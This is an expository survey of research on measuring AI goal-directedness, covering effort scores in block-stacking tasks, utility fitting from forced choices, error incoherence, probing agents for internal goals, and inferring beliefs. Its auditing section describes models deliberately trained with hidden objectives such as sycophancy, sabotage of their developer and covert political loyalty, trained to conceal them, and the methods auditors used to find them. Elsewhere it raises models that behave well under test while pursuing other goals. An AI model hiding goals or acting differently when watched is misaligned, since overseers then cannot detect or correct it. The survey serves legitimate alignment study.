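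All the tasks involve simulated toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, which the model moves by typing commands. In one task, it has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It isn't told their heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%, and it is told that repeated measurements help. In another task, the model is given the heights and has to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, so it doesn't need to measure anything. In a harder version, it also has to build those towers, but each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this, and the model isn't given the heights.

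Nobody can observe R_able directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks. For the two-block tower, they ask the model for the heights of single blocks and record its errors. Each simulation then adds one of these errors to each block's true height in the tower task, picks the two blocks that now seem tallest, and records their true heights. The average over 10,000 simulations is the estimate of R_able. The other tasks need further subtasks, such as listing possible arrangements, comparing them and building a specified one.

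This example uses invented tower heights and scores for two models. With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and a builder who knew every height would average 17.5 cm. Models A and B both average 16.2 cm. Model A measures accurately when measuring is its only task, so its R_able is 17.4 cm and its score is (16.2 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.5. Model B measures badly even when measuring is its only task, so its R_able is 16.2 cm and its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.2 − 15) = 1. Model A scores lower because, unlike model B, it could have built taller towers.

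In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, using three, four and five blocks. Most of the models did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

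The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

The score also differed from task performance. No model did the planning and building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built as well there as when building was their only job. The GPT-4 models built almost flawlessly in isolation but no better than the others in the full task, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly in the same order on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower, which suggests that the score reflects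 a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but left them well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

The method assumes that a short subtask takes less motivation than a long task. A model that was equally careless on both would appear to be bad at measuring and would score 1. A model that deliberately held back on the subtasks would also inflate its score. Everitt and colleagues also point out that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If training has taught a model to keep its outputs short, it may measure each block only once because of that competing goal, and its low score would then be a poor guide to how hard it pursues goals in general.

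Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but left them out because these models often made up the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a different method to study an agent that reasons before it acts, starting with standard tests of ability, then altering the environment and adding further goals to see whether the agent's behaviour still fits. This method guards against mistaking inability for indifference, but it doesn't produce a ratio comparable with the scores from 2025.

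### Preferences fitted to forced choices

A model may also favour some outcomes without being told to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by showing models pairs of short descriptions and asking, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer A or B. The 500 descriptions ranged from receiving a ceramic coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down.

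They put each question to the model 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes form about 125,000 pairs, a program selected roughly 9,000 of the most informative ones. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a random utility model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible values in place of a single number. On each occasion, the language model is supposed to draw one value for each outcome and choose the higher. The probability that it chooses x over y is

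P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where μ is the average value of an outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The fitting program adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones.

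This works only if the preferences are reasonably coherent. If a model prefers the mug to the money, the money to the parrot and the parrot to the mug, no set of averages can reproduce all three choices. Mazeika and colleagues therefore measure coherence by how well the fitted utilities predict choices on pairs that were not used in the fitting. In the conference version of the paper, they report that the utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on such pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

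Across 23 models, the fit was better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Circular preferences were also rarer in more capable models, making up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest ones. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

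The most striking results in "Utility Engineering" are exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, the paper fits a curve a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives there, then calculates how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because of the logarithm, these rates are very sensitive to small changes in the fitted curves. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb / a), where Δb is the gap between their constants, so doubling the gap squares the rate. A ranking of countries may therefore be fairly secure even when the exchange rates are not.

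### How much the question matters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o and changed only the available answers. On a four-point scale, which had no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair of countries. They averaged the ratings and did not fit exchange rates, so they tested the general finding but not the ten-to-one figure.

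Mazeika and colleagues' method has some protection against this problem. If an indifferent model always answers A, averaging over the two orders of the options gives 50%, which counts as indifference in the fit. But the protection fails if the model breaks ties by content, for example by choosing whichever country it associates more with poverty. Such a habit could be coherent and still have no influence when the model is free to call the lives equal. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring one population when asked outright, and they think the forced choices reveal a bias that the denial conceals. Khan and colleagues think the forced choices create the appearance of bias. The choices are consistent with both accounts, so deciding between them would take evidence from situations where the supposed bias could make a difference.

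Models are sensitive to format in other tests too. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking the model to explain itself before rating a cover letter also changed which letters it favoured.

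Allowing neutral answers can make a model's preferences look more consistent or less. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. It produced one ranking by asking the model directly which of two values it preferred, and another by having it choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, presumably because only its firmer preferences then counted. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas brought the correlation close to or below zero for many models, because they gave so many neutral answers that few choices were left for ranking the values.

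A good fit is also weak evidence about choices outside the original list. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers a statement to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of the statement to that alternative, so it should never choose the statement less often as the versions improve. The table shows how often models in the GPT-5.4 family passed this test.

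| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, so coherence of this kind did not simply grow with size. Reasoning made a bigger difference than size, since the smallest model with reasoning beat both larger models without it. The test is strict, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. The ordering also came from other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions and GPT-5.5 vetted them, although people reviewed them in between. Even so, the failures are common enough to undermine the idea that a utility function fitted to one list of outcomes will predict choices about slightly different outcomes.

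Language models' numerical judgments are no more consistent than their choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for judgments such as how much a person would pay for a particular flight or apartment, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results are less direct evidence about the models' own.

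Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weight models generate consumer preferences about air travel, restaurants and products. Each model's most likely answers settled quickly under repeated sampling, and the results depended more on the choice of model than on the wording of the prompt. Something about each model therefore persists across prompts, at least for consumer choices. The models agreed little with one another, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities became more similar as models got larger. The two studies covered different outcomes, so both findings may hold.

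Forced choices, like any other behaviour, depend on a model's expectations as well as its preferences. To separate the two, Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, first ask the model for its probabilities, then fit the utilities that best explain its decision given those probabilities. Their method assumes that the model acts on its stated probabilities.

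### Consistency of errors

Hidden preferences would matter most if they led a model to go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models do this by running a fixed model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of the individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

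error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where the sums run over all the questions. At 0 the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1 its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Coding tasks are the simplest example, because each unit test (an automatic check of the code) counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If a model's code passes a test in 80% of runs, the average result is 0.8 and the average squared distance from a pass is 0.2. Bias² is then 0.2² = 0.04, the variance is 0.16, and error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. If the code passes in only 20% of runs, error-incoherence is 0.2. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a high value can mean that the model nearly always succeeds.

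With many tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are distributed across tests. It is 0.5 for a model that passes each test half the time, but 0 for a model with the same overall score that always passes half the tests and always fails the other half.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used probabilities instead of passes and failures. If y is the correct answer, f is the model's distribution over the options in one run, and f̄ is a suitably defined average over runs, then

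error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[ D(f̄ ‖ f) ]

where E is an average over runs and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term plays the role of bias² and the second that of variance. Other ways of splitting the error gave similar patterns.

The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, faults in real software, and questions designed to reveal risky attitudes, such as a wish to survive. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On all the tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions prompt longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual for that question had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

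The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, with considerable noise. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than how to get there reliably.

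Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced error-incoherence slightly for most models. This is compatible with the main result, which concerns runs in which the model happened to reason for longer, not runs in which the user chose a larger budget.

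RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. Since it is a ratio, it ignores the size of the error, so a model that rarely errs can count as extremely incoherent, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also distinguishes bias due to a lack of ability from bias due to a propensity. The smaller networks in the optimiser experiment missed the target consistently because they could not imitate the optimiser well, which is no reason to think they were pursuing something else. A commenter adds that in some games the best strategy is to randomise, so even a perfect player's choices would vary.

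In reply, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also defended the measure, arguing that a model secretly pursuing a different outcome would reach it consistently, and so would show high bias. This is true if the model pursues that outcome during the test. But if a model behaves well during the test and pursues its own goal elsewhere, the data would contain only its ordinary mistakes. High bias is also weak evidence of a goal, because a simple misconception produces it too.

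*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions whether the result on reasoning length is about models at all. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, whereas a longer argument can support more. Runs with long reasoning would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out, because it controls for the question's difficulty but not for how many answers a long argument can justify.

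The measure also requires a correct answer, because bias is the distance from a target. For open-ended versions of the questions about risky attitudes, Hägele and colleagues could report only how much the answers varied, not how far they were from any intended answer. A hidden goal would be most likely to show in the answers to these questions.

### When the measures disagree

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested directly whether fitted preferences motivate a model. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of choices on unseen pairs. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.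 Three other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so there was no clear effect. The models had room to improve, because an explicit appeal for a strong performance won 76.8% of comparisons against the same prompt without it. Consequences also affected their work. When the prize was funding for a harmful cause, it won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no cause. One reason for caution is that three of the four sets of outcomes consisted of lives saved, so even the low-ranked outcomes were good causes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and their refusals. The fitted utilities may therefore influence what a model recommends without affecting how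 hard it works.

Two hypothetical models in the block-building task show how these measures can disagree. The first ranks any list of outcomes consistently, so its preferences fit a utility function perfectly. It can measure blocks accurately, but it always stacks the first two it sees. Its towers are no taller than random ones, so its effort score is 0. It also makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same blocks, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model measures as carefully as it can, so its effort score is 1, but it measures poorly and finds the tallest pair in 80% of runs with the same blocks. If each run counts as a success or a failure, its error-incoherence is 0.8. When asked about outcomes, it always answers "no preference", so there are no preferences to fit a utility function to. The first model therefore looks more goal-directed when judged by the consistency of its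 preferences and errors, while the second looks more goal-directed when judged by effort.

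## Looking for goals inside the network

Two systems can behave identically in training and still have different goals. If the cheese is always at the far end of the corridor, for example, a mouse that wants cheese behaves the same as a mouse that wants to reach the far end. Evaluators may not think of the test that would distinguish two such systems. A system might also behave well in a test because doing so serves some other goal. Researchers have therefore looked for goals in the network's activations, where a goal might be detectable before the system acts on it.

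### What would count as an internal goal

A state inside a network counts as a goal if it encodes a target, guides the network's actions, and redirects its behaviour towards a new target when someone changes it. A thermostat's dial setting meets all three conditions. It encodes a target, say 20 degrees, it controls the heater, and changing it to 25 makes the room settle at 25. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests based on interventions, to distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the mere appearance of one.

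When editing an activation changes what a network does, the experimenter still has to work out whether she edited something like a goal or something like a belief. In a thermostat, the dial setting resembles a goal and the sensor reading resembles a belief about the room's temperature. Changing either one can change what the heater does. For example, warming the sensor with a candle turns the heater off, even though the dial is still set to 20.

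### The cheese channels

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a real version of this problem. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained a network with 3.5 million weights to find cheese that was always within the top right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after allowing for the length of the path, so the network seems more likely to go to cheese that is close by, even when walls make the route long. Mini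 and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, which roughly follow the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

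A much smaller edit also worked. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a large positive value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. This edit worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner. In mazes without cheese, the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.65 after an edit to one channel and 0.70 after edits to all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

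Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations, but they look more like the thermostat's sensor than its dial. The edit makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, and the network goes there because it still seeks cheese. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted it while the network was running. This made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, as turning down the dial would, but they report that it was often equivalent to stopping the network from seeing the cheese, which again changes the sensor. Turning up the dial should make the network seek cheese more strongly, but adding the same difference did not.

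### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Players can't pull them, so good players plan ahead to avoid a careless push that can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in simulator for trying out moves.

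Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square of the board: from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that used only the 32 activations at the square's own position did far better than probes that used the board itself. The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions grew more accurate as the agent continued to compute, as one would expect if it was improving a plan.

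To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built two sets of 200 levels. Each level had a short route and a long one, for walking to the boxes in one set and for pushing a box to a target in the other. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited its activations, adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate for edits to each of the network's three layers, and for random patterns of similar size.

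| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the decoded plans guide the agent's actions. But the edits changed how the agent pursued its goal, not the goal itself, since it still put every box on a target. Bush and colleagues did not isolate a state that encodes the goal of having boxes on targets, and there may not be one. An agent that only ever has one task does not need to store its goal separately from the computation that turns boards into plans.

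### A language model in a grid

A language model given a goal in its prompt has to keep track of it somehow. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid showing walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from entirely open to maze-like.

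The share of the model's moves that an optimal policy would allow fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a quirk of the layout or a habit such as moving right.

In other grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were steps towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model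 has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at some length how to pick up keys and open doors even when there was no door.

They then looked for a map of the grid in the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began its reasoning text. They trained probes to classify each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A small neural network used as a probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. In 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The map was blurred, in that the probe usually labelled the true goal square correctly but also labelled some of its neighbours as the goal. Its best estimate of the agent's or goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids. Accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% when the activations were taken after the reasoning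 text.

Other probes tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The best got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The 66.5% figure is weak evidence of planning, because by then the model has usually chosen a move in its written reasoning. For the first five moves together, the best result was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because a path through a grid often continues in the same direction for several steps.

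### Wrong moves and the decoded map

An agent that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing its goal if it is mistaken about where things are. To test this, Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map decoded at each step. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4% in fairly open grids and 37.4% in the most maze-like ones, where the model made most of its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial part of the model's failures comes from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

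The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Across the grid sizes, 82.5% of all moves were right on the decoded map and about 87% were right on the real grid, so the real grid predicts the model's behaviour better than its supposed beliefs do. The probe evidently makes mistakes, and a wrong move will sometimes look right on an inaccurate map by chance. This could happen often, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often correct in open grids. A fairer test would compare the decoded map with maps that contain random errors of the same size. Arghal and colleagues also tried allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, and the decoded maps then fitted more moves than the real grid did. They take this to mean that the model plans with a blurred map, but extra candidates make it easier for any move to count as right.

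Editing the map is a better test, but the results were negative. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even when they copied the activations for the grid itself. Copying the grid's activations at every layer did change the move, but that is much like showing the model the other grid. A probe can read the goal's position from the middle of the network, but nobody has shown that the model uses the information the probe reads there to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers. In the maze network, changing one number was often enough, so methods developed on small agents may not carry over.

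### Finding a planted objective

Arghal and colleagues knew the goal because they had written it into the prompt. Safety researchers also want to find goals that nobody intended training to produce. They practise on model organisms, which are models trained to have a chosen trait. In an auditing game, people who don't know the trait try to find it.

The best-known example is "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that looked for this objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One of the teams' methods used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large number of features, many of which people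 can recognise and name.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the game with an AI agent in place of the human teams. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Tools for reading activations were key to its success, but so was a tool for searching the training data. In the same project, the agent also used a model's behaviour to confirm a hypothesis drawn from its activations. The activations suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water.

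Sheshadri and colleagues tried the approach on a larger scale, with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each model, with or without an additional tool, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

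With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that used activations helped only with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and were slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confessing.

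Internal evidence could still make a large difference in particular cases. The investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features about regulation and criticism of government. But an improved method of writing part of the model's reply for it, which needs no access to activations, succeeded in 15 of 16. No internal tool helped expose another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The investigator caught it by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where the invented users worked for Anthropic.

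These tests measure whether a tool helps someone guess a hidden behaviour, which is less than locating a goal. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It describes models trained to promote things such as a fictional dessert brand or the Ptolemaic theory of epicycles. The experimenters identified internal features that were 5 to 22 times as active when a model was pursuing its planted objective. When they suppressed those features strongly enough, the share of answers that promoted the objective fell from 100% to zero. Answers to unrelated prompts didn't mention the objective before or after suppression, so this comparison doesn't show whether suppression damaged the model in other ways. Suppression also only removes a behaviour. A stricter test would edit the features so that the model promoted a different dessert.

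We also don't know how far success with planted objectives carries over to goals that arise on their own, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. Planted objectives may be unusually easy to detect. For example, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

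### Goals that lie partly outside

Rajcic and Søgaard object that an agent's activations need not contain its whole goal. They imagine a mouse that finds cheese because it has learned to look for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in its world, an observer who says that its goal is cheese will predict its behaviour perfectly, although nothing in its brain distinguishes cheese from a lemon. Similarly, an astronaut who sets out for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus even if she doesn't know that the Evening Star is Venus.

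This objection is right about how people ascribe goals, but looking inside is still useful. A researcher who finds that the mouse's brain responds to yellow can predict that it will chase a lemon. She couldn't learn this by watching the mouse in a world without lemons. To predict what it will eat today, she also has to know which things around it are yellow. So the objection mainly shows that researchers need to combine an internal description with facts about the surroundings.

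Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which mouse brains tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. If that is possible, a system can have a goal without encoding the target. Finding an encoded target and redirecting the system by editing it is strong evidence of a goal, but failing to find one doesn't show that the system has no goal.

### One goal, many implementations

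The other objection is that the same goal can be implemented in many ways. Two networks that both seek cheese may use quite different internal states to do so, and one network may contain several mechanisms for it, as the maze network apparently does. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then tried to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights, but neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, although they acknowledge that the choice of classifier may explain the result.

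A simpler explanation for networks with more than one layer is that different weights can compute the same function. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of −2 and −3. Weights of 2 and −3, or −2 and 3, multiply it by −6. No weighted sum of the two weights can separate the networks that multiply by 6 from those that multiply by −6, but running each network on a single non-zero input can. A non-linear classifier could learn the rule for two weights, but larger networks have far more equivalent arrangements, and 1,000 examples may be too few. Information about the task can be present in the weights even when a classifier fails to extract it.

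The studies of trained agents avoid most of this problem because they use activations, which a network produces when it runs on an input, and usually fit the probe to the same network they test it on. A probe for one Sokoban agent doesn't have to work on another agent whose units are arranged differently. Some classifiers transfer between closely related networks. Xu and Rivera trained one on activations from versions of the language model Llama 2 that had learned from either every word of each training example or only one. It could still tell the two kinds apart after training on a different set of maths problems. But the amount of text a model learns from is at best a rough proxy for how goal-directed it is.

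The failed experiment is therefore weak evidence against reading a goal from one network's activations, but stronger evidence against a universal detector that could find the same goal in any network. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about a universal detector, because it tested language models and read their activations. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models the same quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a model showed the quirk about equally often. Even so, tools for reading activations revealed the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. The quirk was often harder to find when the relevant examples had been part of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unintended goal would arise. It was generally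 harder still to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model. An auditor who has validated a tool on one model would therefore have to validate it again on the next, even if the two behave alike.

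## Inferring a belief from answers and choices

To infer a system's goal from its behaviour, we often need to know what it believes. Decision theory offers a way to infer beliefs from behaviour too. Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that the bets a person would make on a claim show her degree of belief in it. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If she would pay up to 60p for it, her degree of belief in rain is 60%.

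Bets can also reveal inconsistent beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. The agent would pay a total of 1.10 for two tickets, each paying 1 if its outcome happens, and would always collect exactly 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. An agent is vulnerable to one exactly when its probabilities violate the axioms of probability.

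We can infer a belief from a bet only if we know how the bettor values the stakes. A person who dislikes risk might pay only 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, even though they think rain has a 60% chance. In the 1950s Leonard Savage dealt with this by considering many choices at once and asking whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain them all. On his theory, an agent's probabilities stay the same when the stakes change. For example, a doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient has a disease should not rise because the test for it has become cheaper.

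A language model can report a probability when asked, but the report is just more text and may have little to do with what the model does elsewhere. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that training could even lead a model to report systematically distorted probabilities. The number also depends on how researchers obtain it. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested this on the same Qwen model in two ways. The discrepancy was 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the first word of the model's output, and 0.122 when the model wrote them out.

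### One hidden number per case

Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden quantity that influences many answers, none of which reveals it exactly. For each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, they suppose that the model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, that the patient has the disease. They ask the model many questions about the same patient and assume that the answers are related only through z, so someone who knew z would learn nothing more about one answer from seeing another.

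Without further restrictions, any set of answers would pass this test, because a single number can store any amount of information in its digits. Suppose a model answers sixteen yes-or-no questions about a patient. Someone could write the answers as the digits of a decimal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and give each question an equation that extracts its digit. That one number would reproduce all sixteen answers, however erratic, even though it had nothing to do with belief.

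Smolin and Wilder rule this out by allowing only very simple equations. For a choice between acting (a = 1) and not acting (a = 0), the equation for question j is

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The number α_j sets how readily the model acts, and β_j sets how sharply its choice depends on its belief. Because β_j must be positive, the model can never become less likely to screen a patient as z rises. This monotonicity requirement gives z much of its meaning, since a number that made screening more likely and a bet on the disease less likely could hardly be a belief that the patient is ill.

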